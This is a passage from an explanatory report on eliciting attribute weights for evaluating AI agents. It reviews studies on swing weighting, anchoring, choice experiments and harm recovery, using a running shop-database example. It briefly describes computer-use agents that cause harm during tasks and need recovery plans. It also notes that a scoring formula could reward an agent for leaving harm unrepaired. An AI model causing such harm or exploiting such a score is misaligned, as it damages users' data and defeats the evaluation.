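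People may ignore the stated range because they already have one in mind. In five of six experiments by Beattie and Baron, which Monat reviews, the range had no effect on the weights. It had a substantial effect in the sixth, which used invented scales of leadership and interpersonal skill that participants could not relate to anything they knew, so they relied on the stated range. Someone who rates the importance of "price" or "lost customers" has years of experience to draw on and may answer with the everyday range in mind.

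Monat gives an example in which an index of 0.62 isn't good enough. A buyer is choosing between three cars that cost 16,100, 16,000 and 15,900 dollars. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The analyst rescales each attribute so that the best of the three cars gets 10 and the worst gets 0, which means a price difference of 200 dollars covers the whole scale. The table shows the total scores when the buyer doesn't adjust the weights for this narrow range, adjusts them partly, or adjusts them fully.

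| Range sensitivity | Weight of price | Accord ($16,100) | Saturn ($16,000) | Cavalier ($15,900) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no adjustment) | 0.70 | 3.0 | 4.1 | **7.0** |
| 0.62 (typical of swing weights) | 0.51 | 4.9 | 3.5 | **5.1** |
| 1 (full adjustment) | 0.18 | **8.2** | 2.4 | 1.8 |

The Cavalier's only advantage over either rival is its price, yet it wins narrowly with swing weights of typical quality. Monat designed the example to show the problem at its worst, so it includes a heavily weighted attribute on which the options barely differ.

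### Splitting an attribute

Weights should not depend on how finely an analyst describes an objective. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, tested this with value trees, diagrams that divide broad objectives into more specific attributes. Every tree had the same three objectives, but the number of attributes under them varied from three to six. Participants gave significantly more weight to the more detailed parts of the tree. The effect appeared with several weighting techniques but was somewhat smaller when the researchers derived the weights from judgements of whole options. They suggest that the effect occurs because people think more readily of whatever the tree spells out.

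Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, propose a more specific mechanism, in which people first divide the weight equally among the attributes they are shown, then adjust towards their real preferences but stop too soon. This would produce both the splitting effect and a general pull towards equal weights. *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making* (2021) treats the pull towards equal weights as a separate bias.

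A simplified version of this mechanism can change the result in the shop. Suppose the owner's real weights are 0.50 for lost records, 0.20 for duplicates, 0.20 for emails and 0.10 for waiting, but the owner always states weights halfway between equal weights and the real ones. The interviewer first asks about these four attributes, then splits duplicates into three kinds (same email address, same telephone number, same postal address), for a total of six attributes.

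| | Duplicates as one attribute | Duplicates split into three |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight of all duplicates | 1/4 = 0.25 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| Weight after moving halfway to 0.20 | 0.225 | 0.35 |
| Run A's divergence score | **0.100** | 0.121 |
| Run B's divergence score | 0.104 | **0.089** |

Run A, which left ten duplicates, scores higher if the interviewer treats duplicates as one attribute and lower if the interviewer splits them into several. These scores assume that the ten remaining duplicates have the same mix of kinds as the original forty. An evaluator could cause this reversal accidentally, for example by copying the attributes from a log that has detailed entries on duplicates but only one line on lost records.

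Jacobi and Hobbs's model estimates the bias and corrects for it. In this simplified case, the starting weights differ by 0.25 and the answers by 0.125, so an analyst who asks both ways can work out that the owner moves only halfway from the starting weight to the real one. The answer of 0.225 therefore implies a real weight of 0.20. The calculation assumes that people start from equal weights and fall short by the same proportion each time, which may not be true of a particular owner.

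Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen object in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (1998) that the early experiments drew conclusions about individuals from averages over large groups, which tend towards equal weights. If one owner gives lost records 0.8 and duplicates 0.2 while another does the opposite, the average is 0.5 for each, although neither owner weighted them equally. Pöyhönen's dissertation *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (1998) repeats the criticism but reports a new experiment in which the structure of the tree still affected the weights. The objection is therefore more a reason to doubt the size of the effect in any one person than to doubt that it exists.

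Some formulas cause splitting effects even when the person makes no error. SMARTER, a short form of the SMART rating method, calculates weights from the rank order alone. If lost records rank above duplicates, lost records get a weight of 0.75 and duplicates get 0.25. If the analyst splits duplicates into two kinds that both rank below lost records, the weights become 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, so the total weight on duplicates rises from 0.25 to 0.39.

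### Disagreement between methods

Swing, trade-off and ratio questions should all give the same weights if they measure the same preferences. Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt (1991), in *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, had 200 people weight the attributes of possible sites for a nuclear waste repository using four methods: ratios, swing weights, trade-offs and pricing out, in which people put a price on each improvement. They also compared the answers with weights from managers at the US Department of Energy. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997), in *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, report that the ratio and swing weights in that study correlated most strongly with each other, while the pricing-out weights correlated with none of the rest. They also warn that highly correlated weights can still differ greatly. For example,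 the weights 0.03, 0.27 and 0.70 correlate perfectly with 0.31, 0.33 and 0.36.

Their own experiment, published in 2001, had 407 participants, mostly students. Each named three jobs or careers they were considering, chose two to five attributes, and weighted them with five methods in random order. For the analytic hierarchy process, some participants used the standard scale from 1 to 9. Others used a "balanced" scale with the same words but mostly smaller numbers, so that "strongly more important" meant a ratio of 2.33 instead of 5.

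| Method | Average ratio of the top attribute's weight to the next |
|---|---|
| Analytic hierarchy process, 1–9 scale | 3.8–3.9 |
| Analytic hierarchy process, balanced scale | 2.2–2.4 |
| SMART | 1.5–1.8 |
| Trade-off | 1.4–1.6 |
| Direct rating | 1.3–1.6 |
| Swing | 1.2–1.5 |

(Each range covers the averages of the groups who used that method.) The researchers attribute the differences largely to the numbers that each method encourages people to use. In swing weighting, 62% of participants used only multiples of ten. In the analytic hierarchy process, people chose each verbal label about as often on the standard scale as on the balanced one. For example, "strongly more important" made up 22% and 18% of answers, respectively. Participants appear to have chosen the words and ignored the numbers, so the scale's designer had a large influence on the weights.

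Despite these differences, all five methods picked the same best job for 69% of participants and produced the same complete ranking for 56%. The researchers conclude that practitioners can use whichever method they like, but should use more than one. This conclusion is generous, because the top job depended on the method for nearly a third of participants. The methods also agree automatically when one job is better on every attribute.

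The experiment also suggests that consistent answers are not necessarily careful ones. Of the 373 people who answered the trade-off questions, 36 were perfectly consistent, and all 36 had rated every attribute as equally important. Another 35 gave answers that implied a weight of zero for an attribute they had chosen themselves. For example, they might say that a job with the worst prospects is no better with the highest salary than with the lowest. An interviewer could have caught both problems, but nobody was there to explain the questions, and participants received no feedback on contradictions.

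### Anchoring on the starting score

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first number one sees. In the classic experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. People guessed 25% on average after seeing the wheel stop at 10, and 45% after seeing it stop at 65.

SMART and swing weighting provide opposite anchors. SMART gives the least important attribute 10 points and scores the others upward from there, while swing weighting gives the most valued swing 100 and scores the others downward. *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation* (Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan, 2022) cites one person who scored the same three attributes 40, 20 and 10 with SMART but 100, 90 and 70 with swing weighting. The resulting weights are 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14 with SMART, and 0.38, 0.35 and 0.27 with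 swing weighting. The swing weights are more equal because scores that stay close to 100 differ little in proportion, while one score can be double another and still be close to 10.

Rezaei and colleagues tested this with 146 graduate students and graduates in Tehran, who weighted the cost, time, pollution and comfort of travelling across the city by metro, taxi or two kinds of bus. Each participant used both methods and the best-worst method, which asks for ratios from 1 to 9. The table shows the average weights of the 84 participants who named the same most and least important attributes each time.

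| Attribute's rank | Swing | SMART | Best-worst method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.367 | 0.425 | 0.555 |
| 2nd | 0.292 | 0.304 | 0.240 |
| 3rd | 0.222 | 0.207 | 0.144 |
| Least important | 0.119 | 0.065 | 0.061 |

As predicted, swing weights were closer to equal than SMART weights were. To make this comparison more reliable, the researchers dropped the other 62 participants, who had changed their minds about which attribute mattered most or least when the method changed. The table therefore leaves out the most unstable answers.

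Rezaei and colleagues also conclude that the best-worst method is less biased, because it compares attributes with both the most and the least important one, and the effects of the two anchors should partly cancel out. They cite an earlier experiment by Rezaei in which the correct values were known. Both SMART and swing weighting overestimated the small items and underestimated the large ones, so a wider spread would have been more accurate. In the transport experiment, however, the correct weights are unknown, and the wider spread could also come from the best-worst method's 1 to 9 scale, which produced unusually large ratios in Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's experiment. Testing the method with a different scale would show how much of the spread comes from the two anchors and how much from the scale.

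### Anchoring in trade-off questions

Trade-off questions have a starting level instead of a starting score. The person improves one attribute from its worst level until the gain matches a full swing on another attribute, and may stop too soon. Sun and colleagues show that the effect on the weights depends on which attribute is the reference for all the questions.

Suppose the shop's owner considers only lost records, duplicates and waiting, with swing scores of 100, 40 and 20. The correct weights are then 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125.

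If the reference is the most valued attribute, the interviewer asks how many of the five lost records would have to be restored to match the value of clearing all 40 duplicates. The correct answer is two. An owner who starts from five lost records and adjusts only halfway to the correct answer will say one, which makes duplicates worth one-fifth as much as lost records instead of two-fifths. The weight of duplicates falls, and the other two weights rise because the three must sum to 1.

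If the reference is the least valued attribute, the interviewer asks how many duplicates the agent would have to clear to match saving the full hour. The correct answer is 20, but an owner who goes only halfway to it will say 10. That answer makes clearing all 40 worth four times as much as saving the hour instead of twice as much, so the weight of duplicates now rises and the other two weights fall.

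| | Lost records | Duplicates | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 0.625 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| Most valued attribute as reference, stopping halfway | 0.714 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| Least valued attribute as reference, stopping halfway | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 |

Both versions include a question that compares lost records with waiting, and the table is based on the owner answering it correctly. The owner proposes too small an improvement each time. This error makes duplicates look less valuable than they are when the improvement is in lost records, but more valuable when it is in duplicates, because a few duplicates then seem to be worth a whole hour.

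Sun and colleagues tested the prediction on 336 people from six European countries, after removing 104 of the original 440 for incomplete or unusable answers. They compared apartments that differed in monthly rent (600 to 1,500 euros), distance to work (5 to 15 kilometres) and distance to the shops (100 to 500 metres). Of the participants, 85% valued the swing in rent most. Each person answered both kinds of question, so differences between people cannot explain the results.

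| Attribute's rank | Most valued as reference | Least valued as reference | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most valued | 0.592 | 0.553 | 0.040 (0.015 to 0.065) |
| Middle | 0.272 | 0.331 | −0.059 (−0.080 to −0.038) |
| Least valued | 0.135 | 0.116 | 0.019 (0.005 to 0.033) |

All three weights moved in the predicted direction. The average shifts were modest, but one participant's weight for the middle attribute differed by 0.66 between the two versions. To test whether this affected decisions, the researchers simulated 100 sets of five apartments, none better than another on every attribute, and ranked each set with both versions of each person's weights. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.69, where 1 means identical rankings. This means the two versions ranked about 1.5 of the ten pairs of apartments in each set differently, on average.

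The results do not prove that anchoring was the cause, because someone who always answered with the middle of the range would produce the same pattern. With linear value functions, that person's weights would be 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 when the most valued attribute is the reference, and 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20 when the least valued is. Starting some people from the worst level and others from the best could separate the two explanations, but Sun and colleagues did not do this.

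The questionnaire also included the interview test for preferential independence, but the article gives no results for it. Some of the difference between the two sets of weights might therefore come from participants whose preferences no weighted sum could represent.

### Corrections that researchers have tested

According to Sun and colleagues, warning people about anchoring or encouraging them to think harder has often had limited success in reducing it. Changing the questions has worked more consistently. In their 2025 study of midvalue splitting, the analyst's starting point shifted the value functions, and the bias shrank when the analyst either added an opposite starting point or offered none.

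For trade-off questions, the researchers tested the best-worst trade-off, which uses both the most and least valued attributes as references. The average weights were 0.581 for the most valued attribute, 0.299 for the middle one and 0.116 for the least valued. The weights for the top two attributes fell between those from the one-sided versions. The researchers take this as evidence that the method reduces the bias, but the result was largely inevitable because the combined method used the same answers as the one-sided versions. With three attributes, the lowest weight must also equal the one from the version that uses the least valued attribute as reference, as it did here.

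A better test is whether the compromise gives weights closer to the correct ones, which can only be checked in a made-up example. For the owner who always stops halfway, the best-worst trade-off gives weights of 0.68, 0.22 and 0.10. For lost records and duplicates, these are closer to the correct weights than those from either one-sided version, but for waiting they are not. The method is therefore a sensible precaution if people stop too soon. However, it needs more questions, and Sun and colleagues say it is unknown whether the extra effort would cancel out the benefit when there are many attributes.

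The balanced scale for the analytic hierarchy process has clearer support. On an index from 0 (no contradictions) to 1, participants judging five attributes scored between 0.34 and 0.39 with the standard scale and between 0.22 and 0.33 with the balanced one. The balanced scale also brought the weights closer to those from other methods. It takes no extra effort to use, though it can't fix the ambiguity of asking about "importance".

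To avoid range errors, Monat instead recommends keeping people's ratings of importance but using global scales, which run from the worst to the best level they can realistically imagine. On a scale from 4,000 to 40,000 dollars, the 200-dollar difference in the car example would shrink to almost nothing. This works if the scale's range matches the one the person had in mind when rating importance, but the analyst cannot observe that range. Monat also argues that combining global scales with swing weights would count the range twice, but in the shop's interview, which combined them, each range counted only once.

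### Repeating the same questions

Other experiments repeat the same question on different days. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, the patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had been waiting. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs came back twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order.

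The researchers analysed answers from the 52 people who had answered at least half of the questions. When nearly everyone agreed on the right patient, people gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time. For the three pairs that divided opinion, they departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time. Someone who does so 13% of the time will contradict themselves about 23% of the time when asked twice, so the departure rate understates how inconsistent people are. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time to every repeated pair.

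Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. On the divided pairs, people took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones, for example 13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one pair. The number of differences between the patients didn't explain the changes either, because the three unstable pairs differed on all five features, but so did one of the pairs with near-perfect stability. The best predictor was the gap between the two patients' totals, calculated using weights estimated from all of that person's choices. Answers changed more often when the gap was small.

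They also fitted a separate statistical model to each session's answers and checked how often two models of the same person predicted the same choice of patient. With logistic regression, the models agreed on 82.7% of all possible pairs, compared with 77.7% for models of different people. Models of simulated participants who followed one fixed rule without error agreed only 89.3% of the time, so more than half of the apparent change between sessions could come from fitting each model to just 60 answers. Anyone who estimates weights from a short series of choices faces the same problem.

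Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale. The patients differed in eight ways, and 404 people completed at least three sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Agreement between models of the same person was slightly lower the further apart the sessions were (a correlation of −0.12), so some people's weights may have drifted.

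Stability varied widely between people, which the averages don't show. The researchers split participants at the median on two measures, the stability of their answers and the stability of their fitted models. Both were relatively stable for 147 participants and relatively unstable for 153. A model trained on some of a person's choices mispredicted the rest 16 percentage points more often in the unstable group, and predictions for that group also tended to get worse over time. An evaluator who interviews ten shop owners once each would not know which group each one belonged to.

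### Noise or preferences in formation

These results have two main interpretations. The first is that people have settled preferences but report them with errors. The owner then has a true weight for lost records, and averaging several answers brings the evaluator closer to it, provided the errors don't all go in the same direction. The second, closely associated with the psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, is that people often have no ready-made weight and construct one while answering, using whatever the question brings to mind. Taken strictly, this view means that averaging answers from different methods gives a mixture of several constructed preferences, not a better estimate of an existing one.

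For their best-known evidence, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people two bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other with a low chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. The opposite contradiction was much less common, which suggests that random errors don't explain the pattern. Naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize because both are amounts of money, while choosing draws more attention to the chance of winning.

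The effects of splitting and of reference attributes are also one-sided, so they cannot be pure noise. However, they do not prove that people construct their preferences. A biased question could consistently distort a settled preference, just as a faulty bathroom scale can always read two kilograms too high for a person whose weight is definite.

The kidney experiments are also ambiguous. People change their answers more often on close calls, which could be because small errors tip a nearly even balance or because people have no firm view when two patients seem about equally deserving. In the larger experiment, about half of the participants came to rely on fewer features over the sessions. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants may have been getting tired, which would make their early answers better, or working out what they thought, which would make their later ones better.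 The simplest noise explanation, that people entered answers by mistake, accounts for few of the unusual answers. In the larger of the 2024 studies, participants were asked to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone do not show why a person's answer changed, and they suggest collecting people's reasons as well. If a shop owner gives lost records more weight in March than in January because a customer complained in February, the owner's preference has changed, and the evaluator should use the later weight. If the owner sees both answers and cannot explain the difference, noise is more likely, though the owner may never have had a firm view.

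An experiment could test the two readings more directly by checking whether the first interview had lasting effects. Researchers would randomly assign half of a group of shop owners to a SMART interview, which starts from 10, and the other half to a swing interview, which starts from 100. A month later, everyone would answer the same trade-off questions. If the two groups gave the same weights on average, the first method had only distorted their answers temporarily. If the swing group still gave more equal weights, the first interview had helped form the preferences it was supposed to measure. The owners would need to have forgotten their original numbers, since people who remember an answer may repeat it to seem consistent.

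## Studies that infer weights from people's choices

Interview methods ask the owner for a number or an exact match, and the wording of the question can shift the answer. Researchers can instead show people pairs of outcomes, ask only which they prefer, and calculate the weights that best explain the choices. Economists call this a discrete choice experiment, and market researchers call it conjoint analysis. The shop's owner would read descriptions of two finished runs, pick the better one, and repeat this for perhaps twenty more pairs.

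### From choices to weights

The usual tool is logistic regression. It assumes that the owner tends to pick the less damaging run but sometimes picks the other one, especially when the two are close:

P(owner picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃ + b₄d₄))

Each d is run B's level on one attribute minus run A's, so it is positive when B did worse. Each coefficient b shows how strongly that difference affects the choice, and b₀ allows for a habit of picking whichever run comes first. A program finds the coefficients that make the owner's actual choices most probable.

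Suppose it finds the coefficients below, with b₀ at zero.

| Attribute | Coefficient | Range | Coefficient × range | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine records lost | 1.00 per record | 5 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Duplicates left | 0.05 per duplicate | 40 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Emails sent by mistake | 0.01 per email | 200 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Minutes the user waits | 0.0167 per minute | 60 | 1 | 0.10 |

Run B lost one more record than run A but left ten fewer duplicates and took five minutes less. The formula's sum is 1.00 − 0.50 − 0.08 = 0.42, which gives a 60% chance that the owner picks A.

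The coefficients depend on the units, so they are not weights. If the log recorded waiting in hours, the coefficient for waiting would be 1.00, the same as for lost records, although the owner's preferences would be unchanged. Multiplying each coefficient by its attribute's range removes the units, and dividing each product by their total, 10, gives swing weights.

Analysts often divide each attribute by its standard deviation instead, which measures how much the attribute varied across the pairs people saw. This also removes the units, but it makes the result depend on which pairs were shown. If lost records had a standard deviation of 0.5 and duplicates one of 12, the standardized coefficients would be 0.5 and 0.6, and duplicates would seem to matter more. A set of pairs in which lost records varied more could reverse that order.

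Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, show that the coefficients split into weights and a scale factor, here the total of 10, which measures how closely choices follow the weighted score. For an owner with the same weights but more erratic answers, the total might be 5, and the chance of picking A would fall to 55%. Raw coefficients can therefore differ between two groups only because one answered more carefully.

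This model estimates the strength of a preference from how consistently the owner chooses. If the owner's choices are perfectly consistent, the program can keep raising the coefficients without limit, and the choices only set bounds on the weights. For example, always preferring A to B would show that a lost record outweighs ten duplicates and five minutes, but not by how much.

### Choices between recovery plans

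*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* applies the method to an agent that must repair damage it has already done. The researchers used a language model to write 775 scenarios and several recovery plans for each. Twenty people with programming skills compared plans and explained their choices, and the researchers drew eight attributes from the explanations. Another 230 people then rated pairs of plans on each attribute using a five-point scale, and chose the plan they would want if the harm had happened to them. This produced 1,130 judgements.

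The table shows the coefficients when all eight attributes are in the model together. The intervals follow from the published standard errors.

| Attribute of the plan | Coefficient per point | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.258 | 0.11 to 0.41 |
| Focus on the core problem | 0.249 | 0.09 to 0.41 |
| Avoiding side harms | 0.089 | −0.10 to 0.28 |
| Communication | 0.086 | −0.05 to 0.23 |
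| Respect for the user's autonomy | 0.054 | −0.10 to 0.21 |
| Likelihood of success | −0.023 | −0.21 to 0.16 |
| Preventing a recurrence | −0.082 | −0.22 to 0.06 |
| Comprehensiveness | −0.319 | −0.52 to −0.12 |

All the attributes use the same scale, so the coefficients are easier to compare than those from the shop study. Each extra point for speed raised the odds of choosing a plan by 29%, while each extra point for comprehensiveness lowered them by 27%. The researchers conclude that people favour fast, targeted fixes over thorough ones. One participant wanted to freeze a website immediately even though the other plan was more thorough.

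Copying these numbers into a divergence score would be a mistake, because the negative weight on comprehensiveness would reward an agent for leaving some of the harm unrepaired. People probably disliked how long and complex the thorough plans were, not that they repaired more.

The small coefficient for side harms doesn't show that people ignore them either. The interval is wide enough that side harms could count as much as speed. The question was also confusing because it asked whether the plan caused side harms, but the scale measured how well the plan avoided them. Anyone who misread the scale and gave a harmful plan a high score would have pulled the coefficient towards zero.

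To see whether the weights changed with the situation, the researchers grouped the words in the scenarios into ten topics and estimated how each topic changed the effect of each attribute. The effect of speed increased most in scenarios about urban routing, and the effect of autonomy increased most in those about mental health support. The effect of communication was 0.31 in scenarios about granting people access to systems, but −0.12 in those about social media. The effect of focus ranged from 0.40 for cloud energy systems to 0.12 for community platforms. The effects of comprehensiveness and side harms did not change reliably.

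Only the differences between the topic effects are informative. Each scenario's topic shares add up to 1, so raising all ten effects by the same amount and lowering the attribute's general coefficient to match would not change any prediction. This explains how focus can have a positive effect in all ten topics.

The topic analysis also examined one attribute at a time. The effect of likelihood of success reached 0.36 in scenarios about AI platforms, but its coefficient was close to zero in the joint model. If plans that seem likely to work also seem fast and focused, an analysis of success alone attributes the effects of all three to success.

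Two people rated each of 130 pairs of plans, and their agreement was low (Cohen's kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). If people pick each plan about equally often, that means they agreed 57.5% of the time. The researchers attribute the disagreement to real differences in values. For noise alone to explain it, everyone would have to depart from a shared preference about 31% of the time, compared with 12% to 14% for the most divisive kidney choices in the repeated-question experiments. But comparing two long plans may be harder than comparing two patients, and nobody in this study judged the same pair twice.

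### One formula for different situations

A single set of weights estimated from many scenarios is an average, so it depends on which scenarios the researchers included. Suppose the shop's owner normally gives waiting a swing score of 20 but raises it to 400 on busy mornings, when customers are queuing at the till. The other scores stay at 100, 40 and 40. Run A has the lower divergence score on a quiet morning (0.075, against 0.117 for run B), but run B has the lower score on a busy one (0.149, against 0.190 for run A).

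An evaluator who wants one formula might average the swing scores over all the mornings in the test. Run B then wins if waiting averages more than 120, which happens when more than about 26% of the mornings are busy. The formula gives the wrong answer for every quiet morning when the share of busy mornings is above that level, and for every busy morning when it is below.

Like the deleted backup in the independence test, the time of day is the same for both runs but changes the trade-off between other attributes. A more precise attribute may solve the problem here too. "Minutes that customers queue" could have the same weight every morning, since it is zero when the shop is empty. Otherwise, the evaluator needs a separate set of weights for each kind of situation, and should decide which kind each task belongs to before seeing the agent's results.

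The harm-recovery researchers instead trained a small language model to learn the variation from the 1,130 choices, then used it to pick the best of ten recovery plans in each of 50 computer tasks. From people's comparisons of the results, they estimated that people would prefer these recoveries to the unaided agent's 67% of the time. The estimate was 61% when a different language model picked the plan using a written list of the eight attributes without learned weights.

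The researchers suggest that the trained model did better because it had learned how trade-offs vary with context. The two versions used different language models, though, so other differences between them may have contributed. A trained model also doesn't provide a list of weights, so an owner who disagrees with a score can't find the number to change.

### Choices between AI teammates

People told to maximize a score may not judge an agent by that score. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, had 287 people play a game in which a person and an AI agent caught moving targets worth different numbers of points. The goal was to maximize the team score. Each person played with two of five agents and chose a favourite, first with one number of targets on the screen and then with another.

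The "Ignorant" agent planned its moves without considering the person's. When targets were scarce, it produced the highest team score, but people chose it in only 20% of its comparisons. The "Omit" agent avoided targets the person was already pursuing. Its team score was almost as high, and people chose it 65% of the time.

The researchers fitted the same kind of logistic model to measurements from the game. People preferred agents whose scores were closer to their own. When targets were scarce, they also disliked agents that took targets they were chasing. There was no clear evidence that the person's or the agent's own score affected the choice. These measurements predicted 62% of choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. People's ratings of the agents, such as how fun they were or how much they felt like teammates, predicted 81% to 84%. This higher accuracy may be partly because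 people who already preferred an agent rated it higher on everything.

Here too, people's preferences depended on context. When there were few targets, people preferred an agent that went for the least valuable ones and left the best to them, but when there were many, they preferred one that stayed in the other half of the playing area.

The stolen targets are the most useful finding for a scorer, because the final score doesn't record them. The shop's equivalent might be an agent that edits a customer's record while the owner is typing in it. Even if the finished database were perfect, the owner might prefer a slower agent that waited. As with waiting time, the evaluator can only score such interruptions if a log records them.

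### The same people, asked both ways

If choices and interviews measure the same preferences, both should give similar results for the same person. In *Choice-based preference disaggregation concerning vehicle technologies*, Dias, Oliveira and Sarabando interviewed 128 potential car buyers in Portugal. Each person answered 14 questions by choosing one of three cars that differed in price, driving range, fuel cost and carbon emissions. A trained interviewer then asked each person midvalue splitting and trade-off questions, and the answers were used to rank six realistic vehicles. Participants could change any part of the ranking they disagreed with.

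Eight people chose a car that was no better than another on any attribute and worse on at least one, so the researchers excluded them. For each of the other 120, a linear program found the value functions and weights that came closest to explaining the choices. It explained all 14 answers for 43 people. Most of the rest had contradicted themselves, and only nine had more complicated inconsistencies.

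One common contradiction involved two cars, priced at 27,000 and 24,000 euros, that appeared together in two questions, each time with a different third car. Fifteen percent of participants chose the 27,000-euro car when the third car was much more expensive, but chose the 24,000-euro car when the 27,000-euro car was the most expensive of the three. Many people seem to have avoided the most expensive car. Showing the shop's owner two runs at a time would prevent a third run from having this effect.

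The weights inferred from choices reproduced a person's full interview ranking for only three to five of the 120 people, depending on the version of the program. This is more than chance would produce, since six vehicles have 720 possible orders, but far too few for an evaluator who wants to know one owner's weights. The average value function did better. With one version of the program, it ranked the hybrid car first, as did more people in the interviews than chose any other vehicle.

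The choices also left the weights very uncertain. In the program's first solution, a person's highest and lowest weights differed by 0.59 on average. In the least extreme solution that the researchers counted as fitting equally well, the average difference was 0.33, and the weights matched the interview rankings better. Reporting only the first solution would have greatly exaggerated how unequal these buyers' weights were.

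Dias and colleagues compared rankings of vehicles, whereas Whichello, Smith and colleagues (2023) compared individual weights in *Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting*. They used both methods, in random order, to ask 459 Dutch people with diabetes about seven attributes of glucose monitors, and rescaled the choice coefficients to each attribute's full range.

Cost and precision had the highest weights in both the choice experiment and swing weighting. But the most important attribute had 14.9 times the weight of the least important in the choice experiment, and only 1.4 times in swing weighting. Participants found the choice experiment easier to understand and answer than swing weighting.

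Whichello and colleagues consider the choice experiment more informative in this case because it separates the attributes more clearly, but clearer separation isn't necessarily more accurate. Anchoring on the starting score of 100 can make swing weights too equal, while people who face a long series of choices may look only at price. The gap between the two methods gives evaluators a reason not to combine their weights, for example by asking some shop owners for choices and others for swing scores.

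### What choices cannot separate

Suppose that in every pair of runs, the one that took ten minutes longer also left 20 fewer duplicates. The owner's choices would show whether having 20 fewer duplicates is worth waiting ten more minutes, but no analysis could give separate coefficients for time and duplicates. In practice, attributes are usually correlated, but not perfectly. The program then returns two very uncertain coefficients, and one may even have the wrong sign.

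Mayer and colleagues' measurements have this problem because they defined inequality as the gap between the person's score and the agent's. Whenever the agent was ahead, the gap equalled its score minus the person's, so a dislike of inequality and a dislike of strong agents would produce the same choices. Only rounds in which the person was ahead could distinguish the two.

Researchers can avoid correlations between attributes by inventing the options and varying each attribute independently, as in the car and glucose-monitor experiments. But some of the resulting combinations are odd. Four of the 14 car questions included a car that no sensible buyer would choose, and researchers can learn little about people's trade-offs from the answers to such questions. An agent's actual runs are more realistic, but their speed, thoroughness and side effects tend to vary together.

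An average can also hide differences between people. Suppose half of shop owners want the agent to ask before each merge, and the other half find the questions infuriating. A model fitted to everyone's choices would give "asks first" a coefficient near zero, even though every owner cares about it. The small coefficient for autonomy in the harm-recovery study could have the same cause, especially since people agreed so little about the plans.

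Fitting a separate model to each person would show how people's weights differ, but it requires many answers from each person. The harm-recovery participants judged five pairs each, too few to estimate eight coefficients. Whichello and colleagues used a compromise, mixed logit, which assumes that people's coefficients are spread around an average and estimates both the average and the spread. An evaluator should report the spread along with the average.

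Choices cannot show how much weight people give to an attribute that never varied among the options. If none of the runs in a study leaked data, the analysis cannot show how bad people would consider a leak, however large the sample.

### Weights from demonstrated behaviour

Some researchers infer weights from recorded actions, without asking anyone to compare outcomes. Hu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *SWIM*, do this for simulated robot arms that move blocks and open drawers. The state of the simulation consists of up to several dozen numbers, such as the position of each block and the angle of each joint. Their method works in two stages:

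1. A program looks at the state at one moment and at how it changed shortly afterwards, and predicts which action the robot took. It multiplies the change in each feature by a number between 0 and 1, called a gate. A penalty pushes the gates down, so a feature keeps a high gate only if its changes help to identify the action.
2. The gates become weights in a measure of the distance between two states, D² = the sum of g × (difference in the feature)² over all the features, where g is the feature's gate.

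For true-or-false features recorded as 0 and 1, this is the weighted form of goal state divergence. The researchers first divide each feature by its standard deviation, so the gates depend on how much the features varied in the recordings. They then train the robot's planning system so that its internal distances match these weighted distances.

Compared with giving every feature the same weight, learned weights raised the share of tasks completed by 0.9 to 1.0 percentage points at the standard settings, averaged over five tasks and two planning methods. With one planning method and the best setting for each task, the gains were 1.0 to 1.3 points on the four block tasks and 6.0 points, from 33.4% to 39.4%, on a scene with drawers and buttons. This second set of figures somewhat overstates the benefit because the best settings were chosen after seeing the results.

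Learning the weights also reduced the effect of irrelevant features. When the researchers added 26 features from unrelated recordings to the 22 real ones, none of the added features had a gate above 0.31, and the same five real features still ranked highest. With equal weights, the extra features reduced success from 75.5% to 74.2%. Learned weights raised it to 75.2%, although this test used a single training run.

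These gates measure which features reveal the robot's actions, not what a person wants. In the task with one block, four of the five highest gates were for features of the arm and one was for the block. Favoring the arm may help a robot plan its movements, but a person who wants the block on a shelf doesn't care about the angle of the third joint.

The method would be especially poor at scoring disasters, because the more carefully the demonstrators avoided an outcome, the less weight it would get. For example, recordings of a competent robot watering the greenhouse never show a fire. A feature that never changes cannot help to predict an action, so the penalty would push the gate for "greenhouse on fire" towards zero.

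### Language models as substitute respondents

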